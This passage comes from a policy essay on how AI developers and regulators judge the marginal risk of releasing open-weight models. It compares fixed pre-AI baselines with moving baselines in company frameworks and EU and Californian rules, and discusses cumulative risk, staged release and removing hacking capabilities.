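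Vapor Panda's campaign links open-weight models more directly to that month's attacks, since it began on 17 October and relied mainly on DeepSeek. But Vapor Panda used known techniques and may have accessed DeepSeek through a hosted service, so the campaign doesn't connect the wave of new flaws to downloaded weights. Lambert also mentioned a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but he considered the cryptocurrency industry a poor guide to whether new flaws were causing new harm, because it had suffered so many thefts before.

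Lambert's original argument relied too much on a quiet month. The four groups in CrowdStrike's study carried out their attacks between May and August, and WIRED reported them on 21 October, at least seven weeks later. Attacks with GLM-5.3 in September might therefore not have become public by the time he wrote. But the missing information is mostly about which model attackers used, and people would have noticed a long failure of banks or power grids anyway. The absence of such a failure is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions for the first weeks after GLM-5.3's release, but much weaker evidence against a steady rise in ordinary break-ins, which victims may discover late or never report.

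## Whether the baseline should move: company policies, laws and the argument

Recorded attacks are too few and too incomplete to show how much open-weight models have added to real harm, but developers still have to choose what to compare their next model with. Several have written that choice into policy. Some use a fixed baseline from before modern AI. Others compare the model with what people can already download, so the baseline rises whenever someone releases a stronger model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction between "static historical standards" and "marginal risk assessments".

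### Company policies

Meta adopted a fully moving baseline in the Frontier AI Framework it published on 3 February 2025. R1 had come out two weeks earlier, probably too late to have shaped the framework. Meta (2025) reserved its "critical" risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, one that "would not occur without this particular model". If two equally capable models are available, neither is uniquely enabling, so a single model on Hugging Face could keep every later equivalent below the critical level.

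Meta also barred the release of models at the next level down, "high". To reach that level, a model had to provide significant uplift towards a scenario. Meta defined uplift studies as comparisons with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models", so the bar for "high" could also rise with each release. In its 2024 weapons trial, Meta had described the control condition only as internet access.

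Meta largely reversed this in 2026. Its successor framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, counts an outcome as "net new" if people cannot achieve it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". The hacking scenarios likewise compare an attack's cost with what would be feasible without frontier AI. A model is now rated "high" if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, even if other models could too. Meta still compares each model with a class of similar ones and promises to publish those models' results, but only as context. Meeting the "uniquely enable" test is still one of two ways a model can reach the critical level.

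The net-new criterion determines which dangers Meta's framework covers. It does not by itself determine what a control group may use, but Meta still replaced a rising baseline with a mostly fixed one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures a model's biological and chemical capability against a fixed baseline. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools available in 2021, so later releases don't change the comparison. A separate provision allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision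 the day after OpenAI published it.

The requirement to remain more protective makes the provision hard to use for an open-weight release. If a rival published the weights of a High-capability model whose refusals anyone could remove, OpenAI could relax the filters on its own closed service and still be more protective than the rival. But if OpenAI published its own High-capability weights, people could remove that model's refusals just as easily. OpenAI did not need the provision for gpt-oss, which it judged below "High" even after fine-tuning.

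Other companies have similar clauses. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft's February 2025 framework measured a model's uplift over current tools, "including currently available open-weights models". Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model that was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Amazon mentioned "existing tools" and gave internet search as its example, so it is unclear whether other AI models count.

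Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The clause also covered a developer "on track to imminently pass" the threshold, so Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards based on a forecast.

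All these clauses depend on knowing what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find this out reliably, since they struggle to assess even their own models. A company might overestimate a rival's model, perhaps by trusting its publicity, or underestimate the rival's safeguards, and then relax its own safeguards without good reason. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI probably underestimated the rival models, which made its own release look riskier by comparison. A company that wanted to justify weaker safeguards would have less reason to underestimate its rivals' models.

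### European and Californian rules

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, developers must protect a model's unreleased weights against theft unless the model is inferior to at least one open-weight model on the market. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, restates this rule.

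This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one that is free to download. It is much less clear how to decide which model is inferior. Reflection's Beam ranked eighth of 13 on a general molecular biology test and narrowly first on a test about dangerous pathogens. A developer could call such a model inferior based on its overall results even though it matched or beat every open model in the area that matters most.

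The exemption covers security and sets no rule on when a developer may publish weights. Williams and colleagues think it is still unclear whether the EU rules also let developers use competitors' models to justify weakening safety measures such as refusals and monitoring.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) appears to use what the public could get without AI as its baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for large general-purpose AI models. On that reading, a developer could discount an answer that is also in a textbook, but not one whose only other source is R1. The exclusion covers information, so it has little bearing on a model that carries out a cyberattack itself.

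OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both the Californian law and the EU Code, is consistent with this. In its second tier for biological and chemical risk, OpenAI again compares help for novices with the tools available in 2021.

| Rule | Starting point for measuring danger | What changes when a comparable open model is available |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Existing resources, including AI models | A new model may no longer count as high or critical |
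| Meta, 2026 | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI | Meta reports the other model's results as context |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (biology and chemistry) | Tools available in 2021 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under conditions |
| EU Code of Practice (security) | Open-weight models on the market | Weaker models become exempt from the security duties |
| SB 53 | Apparently, public sources other than foundation models | Apparently nothing |

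### The case for a moving baseline

Suppose a developer withholds a model that would help attackers exactly as much as GLM-5.3 does. Attackers download GLM-5.3 and lose nothing, while everyone who would have used the new model for ordinary work goes without it. For a given group of attackers:

harm prevented by withholding = number of attempts × (success rate with the new model − success rate with the best alternative) × damage per success

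If the two success rates are equal, withholding the new model prevents no harm, however dangerous both models are. A comparison with internet search would show a large uplift and wrongly suggest that withholding the model would prevent harm. This argument is correct but limited, and even people who worry about open weights accept it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a model which only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. Some work at Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and the others at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

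A moving baseline is also easier to apply. Testers can run two models on the same questions, but nobody can reliably estimate the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic. Once one open-weight model has passed a fixed threshold, the threshold no longer shows which new releases add risk.

Other industries also use relative standards, but theirs usually get stricter over time. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art, so the standard for the next train rises as trains get safer. Developers of open-weight models instead compare a new model with the most dangerous ones available. Because nobody can withdraw those models, this standard can only get looser, unless defences improve enough to make the old models less useful to attackers.

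### How small steps accumulate

The main argument against a moving baseline is that a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable total. If R₀ is the risk at the start and each release may exceed the previous one by a fraction g, the risk after n releases is:

Rₙ = R₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

With g at 5%, ten releases raise the risk by 63%, and the risk has more than doubled by the fifteenth. Every developer could truthfully report an increase of only 5%. The same thing happens in the invented example with success rates of 10%, 16% and 18%. If ten successive releases each add 2 points, the success rate rises from the existing model's 16% to 36%. The last developer reports an uplift of 2 points, although the total uplift over internet search is 26 points.

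Something like this has happened with general ability. On Epoch AI's index, scores rose 4.3 points from Llama 3.1 405B to DeepSeek-V3, 5.6 from V3 to R1 and 1.7 from R1 to R1-0528, a total of 11.6 points in ten months. The risk of misuse may not rise as steadily. It may barely change over several releases and then jump when models become good enough to complete a whole attack.

Accumulation happens only when releases surpass the best existing model. A release that trails that model, as Inkling and Beam did on most tests, does not raise this baseline. Leading developers release the models that do, and a purely relative rule gives those developers a new allowance each time.

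Measurement error makes the allowance bigger than it looks. Reliably detecting a 2-point gap takes about 5,500 people in each group, and Reflection's trial had 20 people in total. If ten developers in turn ran trials of that size, each could find no significant difference from the previous model while the true success rate more than doubled. A rule that permits any increase too small to detect therefore allows larger increases when the tests are weaker, which gives developers little reason to improve them.

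*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same argument about the cumulative risk from models that each look incrementally safe. The paper is probably a version of the 2025 workshop paper by Chen and Alaga that Williams and colleagues cite as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* Developers also accept the point. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound across releases even when each looks acceptable on its own, and OpenAI's researchers said much the same about gpt-oss.

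#### Developers citing one another

A developer can compare its model with one whose release another developer justified by a similar comparison. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and Thinking Machines justified Inkling by comparing it with existing open models. Reflection then compared Beam with gpt-oss and Inkling, among others. This mattered little in Beam's case, because Reflection could have left out gpt-oss and Inkling and still pointed to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. But a weak assessment early in such a chain could support several later ones.

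The problem is worse when several equivalent models come out at about the same time. Each developer can correctly say that withholding its own model would change nothing, even though withholding all of them would change a great deal. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Avoiding any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

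*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the concept of marginal risk using the example of a laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. It argues that other careless laboratories would be a poor excuse for running this one. The argument holds for accidents, because each laboratory adds its own chance of a leak, but it fits misuse less well, because an attacker who already has one suitable model may have no use for a second.

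The discussion under *Marginal risk is BS* raises a more interesting point. The post's author argues that with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be no less than about a tenth of the total. A commenter objects with an example of three developers and an independent 80% chance for each. If those are chances of causing a catastrophe, the sums look like this:

| Chance for each developer | Total risk with two developers | Total risk with three | Added by the third |
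|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99% | 2.97% | 0.98 points |
| 80% | 96.0% | 99.2% | 3.2 points |

The third developer accounts for about a third of the total risk when the individual risks are small, but only about one thirty-first when they are large, because a catastrophe was already nearly certain without it. The commenter's arithmetic is right, but it is a reason not to rely on marginal risk. A low marginal figure can mean that a model is safe or that the total risk was already so high that one more model adds little, and only an estimate of the total can show which is true.

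### What similar scores leave out

The equation for harm prevented uses the best alternative that attackers would actually turn to. Williams and colleagues list conditions under which a company could weaken its safeguards without adding to misuse, but they doubt that those conditions hold. Attackers would have to know that a rival model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

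Recorded attacks support these doubts. Some of the groups that CrowdStrike studied combined models because the models had different restrictions. TeamT5 thought that hackers found Kimi K3 too expensive to use widely, so a model with the same scores at a tenth of the price would give many of them a capability they did not have in practice. So would a model that fits on one chip instead of a dozen.

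Two models with the same average score can also succeed at different tasks. Suppose each solves 30% of a set of hacking problems. An attacker who tries both solves 30% if the models solve the same problems, 51% if their successes are independent, and 60% if their successes never overlap. A table of average scores would show no gain from the second model in any of these cases. Testers could measure the gain by counting the problems that the new model solves and no existing open model does. They would only need to keep the results for each problem.

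Some attackers may prefer a familiar name. If a well-known company releases a model that matches an obscure one, more people will try it, and some of them will have bad intentions. Thinking Machines considered ease of use and access when it assessed Inkling, so a relative assessment can take these factors into account. Most of the published comparisons, however, are test scores.

### Whether one developer's restraint matters

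Developers who favour a moving baseline often argue that if they withhold a model, someone else will release an equivalent. Evidence from 2025 partly supports them, since removing R1-0528 from OpenAI's comparison barely changed the result.

The argument is much stronger after an equivalent model has come out than before. Until then it rests on a forecast, and two developers could each justify going first by predicting that the other would. Even if the forecast is good, the developer still has some responsibility. If there is a 90% chance that someone else would have released an equivalent model, there is a 10% chance that the release made a permanent difference, and 10% of a very large harm is still large. The next step is also not inevitable. Moonshot, which had led on hacking in July 2026, said in October that it had deliberately made its next model worse at hacking.

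In a more careful version of the argument, a release does make a difference, but only until an equivalent model would have appeared anyway. If that would have happened two months later, the release adds two months of misuse. The intervals are short. Between June and mid-September 2026, the most capable open-weight model for hacking changed from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3.

But the months can add up, as the percentages do. A release also helps other developers catch up, because they can study the weights or train on the model's output. DeepSeek used Llama and Qwen models to make its smaller versions of R1. If each of ten releases brings the next one forward by a month, the eleventh arrives ten months early.

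A month's delay also matters more in some fields than in others. GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, so a few weeks' delay might let many of them update first. Defences against a pandemic, such as new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders, take much longer to build, so a month would help little, but several years might help a lot.

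Defenders benefit from open models too. Tse and colleagues point out that security teams can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own systems to find flaws and respond to attacks, without depending on a few closed providers. This helps in cybersecurity because a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. In biology the benefit is slower and less direct, because knowing how someone might make a pathogen does not by itself protect anyone from it.

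A developer that compares a new model's risks with those of existing models should, in fairness, judge its benefits to defenders against the same models. If the new model adds little for attackers because GLM-5.3 is already good enough, it also adds little for defenders, who can download GLM-5.3 too. Defenders may even gain less than attackers from an open release, because closed developers give some defenders access to stronger models that the general public can't use. But many small organisations have no such access, and an open model may be the best tool available to them.

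### Remedies

#### Reporting both baselines

The simplest remedy is for developers to publish both the uplift over a fixed pre-AI baseline and the uplift over current models. In the invented example, a developer would report the 8 points over internet search as well as the 2 points over the existing model, so governments could see how far the total had risen. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which baseline they use, because their policies are inconsistent on this. Meta's 2026 framework, with its pre-AI criterion and its published comparisons, comes close to reporting both uplifts.

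A pre-AI control group is getting harder to assemble. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their links, and researchers can't recreate the internet of 2021. They can block AI summaries and language models, as was done for language models in the eight-week laboratory trial, but people who have used chatbots for years may have become worse at searching without them. Several developers could share a standard set of harmless tasks and one large control group, which would spread the cost and make their results comparable.

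Reporting would make the running total visible but would not stop anyone by itself. A government or industry body could then set a limit on that total. Tse and colleagues similarly ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have shifted the right threshold for release.

#### Absolute thresholds

An absolute threshold directly stops the accumulation for developers who keep to it. METR's template includes one for biology. A model "would not be released with openly available weights" if it performs about as well on biological tests as the models for which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google adopted precautionary safeguards in 2025. The rule applies regardless of what other developers do. METR offers it as example language, not as a recommendation.

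Open-weight models arguably need lower thresholds than closed ones. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should judge open weights by what a well-resourced group could make them do through fine-tuning, and that one such group could publish an unrestricted version for everyone else. Meta's 2026 framework similarly requires testers to train a model in the relevant field before an open release. A model that reaches "high" then needs safeguards robust enough to reduce its risk to moderate. No one has shown how to build safeguards that reliably survive retraining, so in practice this requirement should rule out publishing the weights of a "high" model.

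Absolute thresholds work less well after another developer has crossed one. A developer that keeps to its threshold then withholds a model that would have changed little, and it loses users to the less careful company. OpenAI's adjustment provision exists for that situation, but enough such provisions turn an absolute threshold into a relative one. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible developer would then set the standard for the whole industry. The usefulness of a threshold also depends on how it is defined, and OpenAI would not show METR the numerical thresholds it applied to gpt-oss.

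Tse and colleagues combine absolute limits with a relative scale, under which a model would need lighter testing the further it was behind the best closed models. But Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models on ExploitBench, and the British and American institutes still concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself. As closed models improve, an open model with the same dangerous ability would qualify for lighter and lighter checks.

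#### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in steps. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered broader access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it publishes the weights, a developer can watch how people use the model, fix problems or stop the release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

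Staging delays the rise in the baseline but does not reduce it. Once Z.ai had published the weights, attackers had the same GLM-5.3 they would have had without the earlier steps. The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it, and therefore on how long it lasts and who gets early access. Z.ai planned to delay the weights by two weeks, which may be enough for a browser maker to fix a few flaws but hardly enough for hospitals and small companies to install the fixes. Staging would achieve more if the developer named in advance the test results required for each step and was prepared never to publish the weights if the model fell short.

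#### Removing the dangerous capability

Moonshot says it limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro itself. A purely relative rule would not have required this, because GLM-5.3 was already available and Moonshot could have matched it while truthfully claiming to add no capability. A developer can evidently have reasons for restraint that don't come from a moving baseline.

How much the reduction achieves depends on whether it survives further training. Tse and colleagues report that methods that try to make a finished model forget something tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have undone state-of-the-art versions by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

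Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, at least in biology. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which such filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. But OpenAI found its own filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering also can't stop someone from giving a model the missing information later by connecting it to a search engine or a set of papers.

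Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, such as finding security flaws. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether data filtering can remove the offensive skills and keep the defensive ones. A model with no offensive ability might therefore also be worse at checking code for flaws, which would hurt people who use open models to defend their systems.

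Worst-case fine-tuning would show whether Moonshot's reduction in hacking ability lasts when someone trains the model further. Testers could give Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 the same additional hacking training and tools, then compare them. If Kimi K3.1 Pro quickly returned to Kimi K3's level, the reduction would mainly affect people who use the model as released. If it stayed well below that level, Moonshot would have shown that a developer can publish a strong general model without adding much to what attackers can do.

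Even a lasting reduction would leave the baseline at the level GLM-5.3 set. It would prevent the next increase only if the other developers near the frontier did the same. A limit on the running total would give them a reason to do so, which a relative rule does not.
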